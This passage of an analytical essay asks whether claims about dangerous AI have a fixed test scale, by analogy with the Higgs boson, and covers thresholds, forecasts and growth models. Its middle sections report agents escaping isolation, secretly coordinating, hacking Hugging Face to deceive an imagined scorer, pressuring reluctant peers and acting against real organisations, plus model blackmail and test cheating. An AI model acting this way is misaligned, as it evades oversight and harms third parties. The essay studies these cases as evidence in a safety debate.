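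Even with the bound, the original claim that a Higgs boson exists at some mass cannot be refuted, because the particle could be heavier than the bound allows. But a Higgs boson that heavy would not do what theorists had proposed it to do, so its supporters would have to give up the claim that made it worth looking for.

A bound also doesn't rule out every way to explain away a failed test. In a 1970 essay on scientific research programmes, Imre Lakatos imagined astronomers who see a planet stray from its predicted path. They propose an unseen second planet, and when telescopes fail to find it, they propose that a cloud of dust hides it. They respond to each failure by adding an assumption instead of accepting a refutation. Physicists could likewise explain a missing Higgs boson by proposing that it has a higher mass or that it decays invisibly. The unitarity limit blocks the first explanation,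 but checking the second requires better detectors or a measurement of W boson scattering.

Lakatos concluded that scientists should judge a series of theories by whether it keeps predicting new facts, and that they can reasonably continue with one that is doing badly, because it may recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that this advice has no force without a time limit, and that any limit would be arbitrary, since a theory that deserves more time today may deserve more tomorrow. A test scale partly addresses this objection because it comes from the physics rather than from a rule about how patient scientists should be. It is also expressed in energy rather than time, so slow funding does not change it.

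Other philosophers deny that good science needs anything of this kind. Larry Laudan argued in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983) that Popper's criterion leaves the status of well-supported existence claims unclear, including the claim that atoms exist. Scientists accept that atoms exist because extensive evidence supports the idea, and they never needed a point at which a failed search would have refuted it. Sean Carroll argues in *Beyond Falsifiability* (2019) that physicists should judge theories by how well they account for the data, even if parts of those theories cannot be observed.

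Neither was writing about no-lose theorems, but the history of particle physics supports their view that such bounds are rare. Wulzer lists only four, and one of those is beyond the reach of experiments. The evidence for dark matter is strong, yet physicists would have no reason to look for dark matter particles if they had to know the test scale first, so the lack of a bound is not a fault in a hypothesis.

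Whether a theory fixes where its test must occur affects what a failed search can achieve. In 1980, physicists who had failed to find a W boson below 30 GeV could name an energy of several hundred GeV by which the question had to be settled. Physicists who fail to find a dark matter particle cannot name such an energy unless they first assume how dark matter formed, so they have to decide for themselves when to stop searching.

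## Checking claims about dangerous AI for a fixed test scale

Claims about dangerous AI mostly concern systems nobody has built yet, much as claims about the Higgs boson once concerned a particle nobody had seen. Physicists could still name an energy by which experiments had to settle the question. To fix the scale of its test in the same way, a claim about AI would have to meet the six conditions the Higgs argument met. The first is a measurable quantity that grows towards a firm limit.

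### The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking.

Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a system to improve its score. Nobody writes down the system's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favoured humans who left many descendants but also produced a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. They expect training to produce equally unpredictable preferences, "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". A sufficiently powerful AI, they argue, would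 then kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

They also claim that engineers cannot learn to prevent this by trial and error. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the passage and then criticises it. The book describes the central difficulty as "navigating the gap between before and after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After it, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it "on the first try".

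The scale in this argument is an AI's power relative to that of everyone who might resist it, and nobody has an instrument to measure this. The crossing point is defined by its consequence, as the power at which an attempt to overpower them would succeed. Physicists could likewise have defined their limit as the energy at which the theory fails, which would have been correct but useless for designing a collider until somebody calculated the value. AI developers have named capability thresholds and forecasters have named dates, but nobody has derived the crossing point from measurements.

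The argument contains something like a limit that holds whichever side is right. People can resist only so much, whatever an AI wants, so there is presumably some level of power at which resistance fails. Unlike the unitarity limit, which physicists can't change, this level depends on what people do. Better computer security raises it, and putting AI systems in charge of weapons or power grids lowers it. An AI could therefore pass it without becoming more capable.

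A superintelligence, once built, either kills everyone or does not, so the list of outcomes is complete. Testing which outcome would occur is difficult because the decisive test might be the catastrophe itself, which would leave nobody to learn from the result.

On this view, good behaviour in weaker systems provides little reassurance. Yudkowsky and Soares call large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, "noisy sources of evidence" about their own motives. Developers train an LLM first to imitate human writing and then to be a friendly assistant, so it will give friendly answers whether or not its underlying goals are friendly.

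An older page on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky reportedly wrote most of, came closer to naming a point. The page concerns strategies that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. It predicts that an AI with goals should adopt many of them once it has "a broad strategic understanding of its own situation". Such an AI would know, for example, that it is an AI running on a computer and surrounded by programmers whose behaviour it can predict.

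Current chatbots can state all of these facts, so critics conclude that the strategies should already be common. A defender can answer that reciting a fact is different from using it in a plan. Without an agreed measure of strategic understanding, neither side can show whether AI systems have reached the point at which the strategies should appear.

### The claim that current systems say almost nothing about later ones

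Yudkowsky and Soares treat current systems as weak evidence, and Ruthenis (2023) goes further in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

Ruthenis argues that the two sides are discussing different kinds of system. The traditional worry concerns systems that plan as humans do, by modelling the world, hiding their intentions and acting on their own values. The reassuring studies concern LLMs, which in his view cannot do this. He accepts those studies, but concludes from them that LLMs are not on the way to general intelligence, rather than that general intelligence would be safe. He argues that whatever limits the danger of LLMs also limits their ability, so a company that removes the limit on ability will also remove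 the limit on danger, possibly without noticing.

This leads to the prediction that LLMs a thousand times larger, trained with the methods of 2023, would not have agency (the ability to pursue goals of their own) and would not invent new scientific fields by themselves.

In the discussion of the essay, a reader asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, and he described a test. Someone gives an AI an ordinary job, such as writing software to analyse data. Partway through, the AI runs into a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. It recognises the problem instead of making up an answer, develops several layers of new theory, each building on the last, and delivers software about as good as a human programmer's.

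He added that AI systems would have to do this often, in most fields and with little human help, about as easily as GPT-4 could write a graduate-level essay. If a system of roughly the type that existed then did this and was still as safe as LLMs were at the time, he would count that as significant evidence against his view.

Few people in this debate have been as specific as Ruthenis, who chose an observable ability as his test and described it before any system had passed. But he did not say how often an AI must succeed or who would judge whether its theory was new. The test can also refute only his view. If LLMs of one size fail it, the opposing view that a larger one will pass could still be true.

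By August 2026, the mathematical half of the test looked closer to being met than it had in 2023. According to *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, and OpenAI had published ten more results that month. These advances were generally counterexamples or new applications of known techniques, not quite the layered new theory that Ruthenis asked for. But new results are appearing every few weeks, so that description could soon be out of date.

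One commenter objected that "nearly no data" was an overstatement, because researchers can learn a good deal from careful experiments on current systems, such as deliberately building a small model with a suspected fault and studying it. The commenter would have accepted the narrower claim that well-behaved chatbots are not much evidence about more powerful systems. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been accurate, but still held that the limitations of present systems need not apply to an AGI.

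Another reply suggested asking how strongly a system must pursue goals to reach a given level of ability. LLMs might have had to be as goal-directed as chimpanzees to be as useful as they are, but they didn't. Of everything proposed in the exchange, this required level of goal-directedness comes closest to a quantity that one could plot against capability. If researchers could measure goal-directedness and found that it rose steadily from one generation to the next, they could at least extrapolate, but they would still need to know what level is dangerous.

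### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they begin their essay by acknowledging that critics expect this work to destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that predicts something about the systems that come before superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an existing superintelligence, but they write that a theory of AI training "with no testable predictions about earlier systems" is "functionally unfalsifiable".

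Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues think this is some evidence that its motives are friendly. If friendly behaviour is no evidence of friendly motives, they argue, one could equally suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate LLMs or how easily companies would make them behave well, and later maintained that their theory had always allowed for it.

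However, Yudkowsky and Soares do cite current systems. Their online appendix lists six kinds of behaviour, including blackmail by one of Anthropic's models, regular cheating on coding tasks by another, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They write that these cases look like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is distinctly human. People also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, so the list fits a theory of human drives better.

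Both sides are interpreting behaviour they already knew about, but probability theory can hold them to their interpretations. If seeing some behaviour makes a theory more likely, then looking for it and not finding it must make the theory less likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI with alien drives has a 90% chance of cheating on a test and an AI with human-like drives has a 60% chance. Seeing the AI cheat multiplies the odds in favour of alien drives by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and seeing it behave honestly multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Anyone who counts cheating as evidence for alien drives must therefore count honesty as evidence against them, and in this example the evidence from honesty is stronger. But outsiders can check this only if the theory's supporters state such numbers before the test. Even then, the result would change the odds gradually and would not show by what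 capability level the question must be settled.

### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the Yudkowsky-Soares claim can reply that an endpoint may be predictable even when the path to it is not. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can confidently predict the result, but not the grandmaster's moves. The Higgs argument was a prediction of this kind, since it guaranteed a discovery without specifying what it would be. Yudkowsky and Soares's failure to foresee LLMs is therefore weak evidence against their conclusion.

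The chess prediction is reliable because chess has a measured scale. In the Elo rating system, a player who is D points stronger has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 800 points gives 99%. Players have tested the formula in an enormous number of games. No comparable rating covers both humanity and an AI that might fight it, and there are no past games to calculate one from. The analogy makes it plausible that a large enough advantage would be decisive, but it doesn't indicate how large.

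Another reply is that dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical. If a person can think of a way to deceive the people training an AI, a future AI might think of it too, even though present ones can't. The commenter added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the set-up as artificial.

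Particle physics supports part of this argument. Even without a Higgs boson, W boson scattering would have been weak at low energies, and nobody took that as evidence that it would stay weak at higher energies. But physicists could calculate how the scattering would grow with energy. The argument about AI would be much stronger if it predicted how often milder forms of the behaviour should appear in weaker systems.

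A third reply is that the claim that every superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone is falsifiable, because a single harmless one would refute it. Its denial, that at least one such system would be harmless, is an existence claim of the kind that Popper said no observation can refute.

Suppose the claim is instead that AI will become deadly at some unspecified level of capability. This has the same form as the claim that a Higgs boson exists at some unspecified mass. No number of harmless systems can refute it, but a single deadly one would refute the opposite claim, that no AI will ever be deadly. Falsifiability therefore depends on how a claim is worded. Unfalsifiability is a fair criticism of a warning, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

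Critics also complain that the warnings describe many routes to disaster, so ruling out one merely leads to another. Aircraft can also crash for many unrelated reasons, and few people would call aviation safety unfalsifiable. But aviation engineers have the advantage that they can compare their estimate of the total risk with the number of crashes per million flights.

### The claim that iteration will keep AI safe

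Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to become safer the way cars, aircraft and electricity did, with people releasing successive versions, watching for problems and correcting them. In their account, LLMs became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed faults and patched them, not because a single discovery solved alignment.

They doubt there is a sharp gap between "before" and "after". They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar range, where they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. During that period, people will be able to observe and correct problems.

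Gradual progress does not by itself remove the gap. The calculation of W boson scattering also gets worse gradually, but it is still unusable above a certain energy. Similarly, AI could pass through a broad middle range and still reach a point beyond which mistakes can't be corrected. Safety then depends on whether repairs made in the middle range continue to work above it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will, and compare AI systems to dragons that will turn on their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that we can learn nothing about safety from how imaginary animals grow.

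Iteration works only if people discover each fault before it does irreparable harm and the repair holds in the next, more capable system. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is evidence that both conditions have been met so far. However, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect engineers to be able to correct systems too weak to resist. The two sides predict much the same thing up to the gap, so success there does little to show which is right.

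Barnett and colleagues don't say by what level of capability the claim about iteration should have failed if it were false. They give no measure of controllability, no rate at which repairs may fail, and no level at which the middle range begins or ends. By the standard they apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, this claim has a similar weakness.

| Condition | Yudkowsky and Soares: a superintelligence would kill everyone | Ruthenis: current AIs say almost nothing about AGI | Barnett and colleagues: iteration will keep AI safe |
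|---|---|---|---|
| A calculated quantity grows along a measurable axis | No. Power relative to humanity has no unit | No. Generality is described but not measured | No. Controllability has no agreed number |
| A limit holds whichever side is right | Partly. Resistance is finite, but the limit moves | No | Partly. Some harm is irreversible, but nobody knows how capable an AI must be to cause it |
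| Measured constants fix the crossing point | No | No | No |
| The outcomes cover every possibility | Yes, once a superintelligence exists | Partly. It is unclear what counts as an LLM | Yes, if "safe" means that no failure is irreversible |
| A test can reach the crossing point and detect each outcome | Only by building the system | Yes for the mathematical ability, less clearly for hidden planning | Only for failures that people survive |
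| A null result is informative | Hardly | Hardly | Only about systems already tested |

### The 2026 incidents as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

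Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions themselves) found a way to exchange messages although each was supposed to work alone. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

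The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers, although early accounts assumed that they wanted to steal them. The instructions, however, required a particular approach, and the benchmark designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs could not be solved that way. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

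The investigators looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The scorer interested 97 of them and was the main motive for about 60. Around 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents, although in the wider set of records many helped others in ways that set back their own task. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part for that reason, but such concerns rarely changed what they did.

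These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had itself taken part in the attack, did the classification with limited human checking. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded the two questions on which Yudkowsky and Soares differ most from Barnett and colleagues: how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

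### How each side read the attack

Many people who already worried about AI saw the Hugging Face attack as what they had expected. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, titled her piece *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026). 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, called the attack a warning shot in *'Warning shots' for AI*. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander called it a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended.

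Alexander could point to a prediction made in advance in AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025. AI 2027 argued that early LLMs seemed harmless partly because they only answered questions. It predicted that companies would then train AI systems to complete long tasks, which would give the systems goals based on succeeding at those tasks. The attack fits this prediction well. But the prediction is about the kind of goal an AI acquires, and an AI that cheats to get a high score could be very different from one that kills everyone.

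Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives a more alarming reading than the joint report. She had expected a few agents acting separately, but found a large group working together over several days. Compared with known cases of cheating from six months earlier, she thought the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She bases this on its scale and on the agents' cooperation, ambitious goals and deceptiveness. None of these has an agreed unit, so if another observer put the same incident at 5% or 90%, nobody could show who was right.

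The attack also fits what Barnett and colleagues wrote eight months earlier. They thought the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, and their examples included reward hacking, in which an AI exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. The agents did this on a much larger scale. They cheated in a test, formed teams and pressured reluctant members, all of which people do too. A supporter of "alien drives" could answer that few people would break into another company to deceive an examiner who did not exist.

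Some agents ended their own runs early so that others could learn from the result. The theory that self-preservation helps with almost any goal can accommodate both this behaviour and its opposite, because an agent that cares about a shared goal may have good reason to sacrifice itself. For the agents' behaviour to test the theory, its supporters would have needed to say in advance which one to expect.

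Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models in the attack any alignment training. If so, the attack would not show that such training fails, though he was unsure whether the training would have prevented it. The later investigation only partly settled the question. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and OpenAI withheld some details of its training. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already available to the public, but these copies ran with its cyberattack filters switched off.

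*Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* describes the episode as part of a long media campaign to make OpenAI's products look powerful. Alexander thought this unlikely because OpenAI's chief executive said the company had paused training afterwards, and a company probably wouldn't invent an incident that delayed its own products.

Alexander also criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for treating the limited damage as reassuring. He replied that the first rain from a hurricane is also light, and that a person with early cancer may have only a cough. His argument is sound if we already know how the danger grows. Meteorologists know that hurricanes get stronger towards the centre because they have measured many of them. But the two sides disagree about whether and how the danger from AI grows.

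### Whether the incidents show that iteration works

The days before the attack provide a more direct test of iteration. According to Wijk and colleagues, heavy agent activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and addressed the weakness that had let agents take administrative control of the system. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the system, which also erased the messages agents had left, and the next day approved a restart. By 8 July agents were exchanging unsanctioned messages again, and by 13 July they had regained administrative control.

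OpenAI had found a fault and repaired it, but similar behaviour returned within days with much worse consequences. A critic of iteration can fairly count this as a failure. However, the company may have misidentified the fault, since the repair dealt with the agents' access rather than their inclination to cheat.

A supporter can argue that the attack did damage but that people could learn from it, which puts it in the middle range that Barnett and colleagues had described. OpenAI deactivated the research model, let outside investigators read more than a thousand records and published its own account. Nobody has reported irreversible harm.

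The UK's AI Security Institute soon had a similar problem. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its cyber evaluations repeatedly took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, without success. The evaluation began nine days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. Again, a critic can say that the lesson did not spread, and a supporter can say that the attempts failed and the institute published a report.

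Barnett and colleagues' essay doesn't specify how many recurrences, how long a delay in detection or how much damage would count against iteration. The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone did not require an attack like this at this level of capability either, so a July without one would not have refuted it. The incidents are good evidence that current agents will sometimes break rules and cooperate to succeed at a task, so they count strongly against the view that LLM agents are incapable of this.

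Ruthenis's prediction is harder to judge. He expected larger LLMs not to acquire agency, and these agents pursued a shared plan for days. But his prediction applied only if developers kept the training methods of 2023, and they have since trained models much more heavily on long tasks. He had also warned that a company might change its methods and still think of the result as just an LLM. The attack could count against his prediction or be an early case of what he feared, depending on how much training has to change before his prediction no longer applies.

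### Null results that postpone the test

Experimenters can rule things out for AI systems much as they did for the Higgs boson. Suppose they run an agent 1,000 times in a situation where it could break out of its test environment, and it never tries. If each run independently has probability p of an attempt, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000. This is below 5% for any p greater than about 0.3%, so the experimenters can exclude higher rates at 95% confidence. They also have to assume that the agent doesn't behave better because it recognises the test.

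Such a result covers one model in one kind of situation. Each search for the Higgs boson also covered only some masses, but unitarity set an upper limit on the masses that had to be checked. No comparable argument limits the number of AI models and situations to check.

When a more capable model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore say that it is still on the near side of the gap, and Ruthenis can say that it is not yet an AGI. After a failure that people survive, supporters of iteration can similarly say that people can learn from it. Both responses may be correct, but both postpone the decisive test to a later, more capable system.

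If physicists searching for the Higgs boson had found no strong WW scattering, they would have gone back to lower energies, which they already knew how to reach. Researchers who find no dangerous behaviour in today's AI have no calculation that would justify looking again at weaker systems, so they wait for the next model. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, each later test is more dangerous than the one before.

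## Judging capability thresholds, forecasts and growth models as substitutes

Nobody has calculated the point at which the argument over dangerous AI must end, but some people commit to numbers in advance. Developers and lawmakers name levels at which they will require safeguards, forecasters name dates, and economists have calculated how strong a feedback loop would have to be for AI research to keep speeding itself up. Any of these might serve part of the purpose that the 1 TeV limit served for the Higgs boson.

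### Levels at which duties begin

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, named in advance, at which certain duties begin. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI chose areas where it could see how AI might cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

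Lawmakers have often relied instead on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

| Threshold | Level | What begins there | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Meaningful help for people with basic training in making known weapons, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release | How much help is meaningful |
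| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt until OpenAI has set standards for safeguards | How many systems, and how well protected |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same halt | What counts as a generation |
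| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Whether the model is dangerous |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ training operations | Published safety information and incident reports | Whether the model is dangerous |

The computation used to train a model is easy to estimate. A common rule is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of text fragments in its training data, then by six. By this rule, a model with 100 billion values trained on 17 trillion fragments just passes the EU's threshold. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that estimate, a model just below the EU's threshold in 2026 can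 do what would have taken nine times as much computation in 2024.

OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities directly, which makes them more relevant and harder to measure. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached it. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then wrote a new test with 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Working with experts, Astra also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser. OpenAI weighed these results together because no single score defines the level.

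Anthropic had acted on a similar doubt in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Acting before one is certain makes sense for a precaution, but it means that the date on which a company announces a threshold partly reflects how cautious the company is.

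Because of Astra's new status, OpenAI held back some large training runs until 28 August and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The status did not settle the dispute over danger, because neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor Barnett and colleagues had predicted whether a model at this level would try to escape human control.

In OpenAI's own tests, the more capable model broke the rules less often. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which agents had attacked Hugging Face, and added tempting targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra, the more capable attacker, in none. OpenAI designed these tests after the attack, so the improvement may be specific to that kind of failure. OpenAI later held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time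 to meet the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

A company can also rewrite its thresholds, which physicists could not do with the unitarity limit. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already revising the framework in August. By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. Requiring these reviews may well be safer than waiting for a model to reach a threshold.

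### Choosing a number for self-improvement

The Critical level for self-improvement is the closest of OpenAI's thresholds to a numerical one. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its model o1 to its successor o3, completed in four weeks. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold comes too late, because at five times the normal speed, seven months of research produce nearly three years of progress. It adds that OpenAI certifies the result itself and has not defined a generation of improvement or said how long "several months" is.

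The critic notes that Anthropic used a twofold speed-up instead of a fivefold one. Published unitarity limits differ by a similar factor, but they are estimates of where the same calculation fails. The choice between a twofold and a fivefold speed-up is a matter of opinion about how much acceleration is too much, and no measurement could show which is correct.

In December 2026, OpenAI proposed a numerical scale that all developers could share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal came hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward legislation on the pace of AI development.

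OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower values. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories would struggle to compare their values. Perplexity also does not reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal software, so outsiders cannot check them.

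Altman and Brockman would raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grows, and they say society should decide how far AI should surpass people. Such a limit may be useful, but it reflects a decision about acceptable risk and cannot show whether the people who fear AI were right.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon at least gives AI ability a unit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the system's success rate, which falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

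Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. Early in 2026 it reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. Few measures of technology have grown as much and as regularly as this one, which doubled more than ten times in about four years.

However, METR said in May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them take people that long. Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable. METR could not have used those tasks to determine whether she was right. Particle physicists avoided this problem because they knew, before they built their collider, what energy it had to reach.

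METR has since tried a measure in dollars. According to The Decoder, METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had six AI models work on the same problem with a budget of up to $10,000 each, and they contributed little.

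The measure has a natural crossing point, where an AI's next improvement costs as much as a person's. The time horizon has no such point, since nothing in particular happens at 16 hours or at 100. But the crossing point, after which AI is the more expensive choice, depends on wages and computing prices. It indicates whether a person or an AI should do the work, not whether the work is dangerous.

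### A forecast compared with a calculated limit

Some forecasters use the time horizon to predict when AI will take over a whole job. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace an AI company's entire programming staff. To get a date from the trend, they need the present horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon an automated coder would need. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, written with Halstead, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo has also lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one.

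A year of work is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times METR's 16 hours. In a simple extrapolation with a doubling every four months, that takes seven doublings, so the automated coder would arrive after about 28 months. If the requirement were three years of work, it would arrive after about 34 months. Cutting the requirement to a third therefore brings the date forward by only about half a year, because a factor of three is fewer than two doublings.

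The forecast depends more on the doubling time, which averaged about seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, even the one-year requirement would take 49 months to meet. The forecast is fairly stable if the recent trend continues, but it changes by almost two years if the older one returns.

Physicists also had to choose how large a partial wave to accept, but their choice had a fixed maximum, and G_F determined the rest of the unitarity limit. Nothing comparable to G_F or that maximum constrains the required horizon. Nobody has measured how well a one-year horizon on METR's tasks predicts success at running a company's software, which involves unclear aims and changing plans. Kokotajlo's estimate was a judgement, so he could reasonably change it.

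If no automated coder exists after 28 months, the forecasters will have been wrong about the date. They could raise the requirement or lengthen the doubling time and still hold that AI will automate programming. If an automated coder does arrive on time, people will still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

### The condition for self-sustaining AI research

Growth models come closer to the Higgs argument, because economists derive a critical value from an equation instead of choosing it. In these models, AI helps researchers improve AI, and the better AI then helps them more. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. The models produce an explosion only if the help grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

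Let A be the efficiency of AI methods, so that doubling A halves the computation needed for a given ability. Let R be the total research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI systems that do research. A standard equation from the economics of innovation gives the rate at which A improves as

dA/dt = c R^λ A^(1−β)

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

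growth rate = c R^λ A^(−β)

If research effort stays the same, growth slows as A rises, because each further percentage gain is harder than the last. Now suppose that better AI adds to the research effort, so that R grows in proportion to A^m. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λm − β). It rises with A if λm is greater than β, or in other words if

F = λm/β > 1

F is the feedback parameter. When F is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up even if no company hires another researcher or buys another chip, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

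If λ and β are 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year, each later doubling takes 2^(1−F) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | F = 0.5 | F = 1 | F = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Third | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Fifth | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Ninth | 16 years | 1 year | 3 weeks |

With F at 0.5, AI still speeds up research, but progress slows over time unless people add more effort. With F at 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 years.

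Like the probability above 100% in W boson scattering, the infinity means only that the equation must stop applying before then. One reason, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that every turn of the loop takes time. Developers have to train, test and install a new system before it can help build the next. If that takes at least a month, the ninth doubling cannot happen in three weeks unless a single new system brings more than one doubling.

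The same paper shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. For example, if dA/dt equals A log A and A starts at 2, A reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 170 after two and a million after three, but is finite at every moment. A value of F just above 1 would therefore be weaker evidence about what follows than the simple equation suggests.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. He defines a reproduction number, like the one that tells epidemiologists whether an outbreak will spread:

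R_AI = χa/σ

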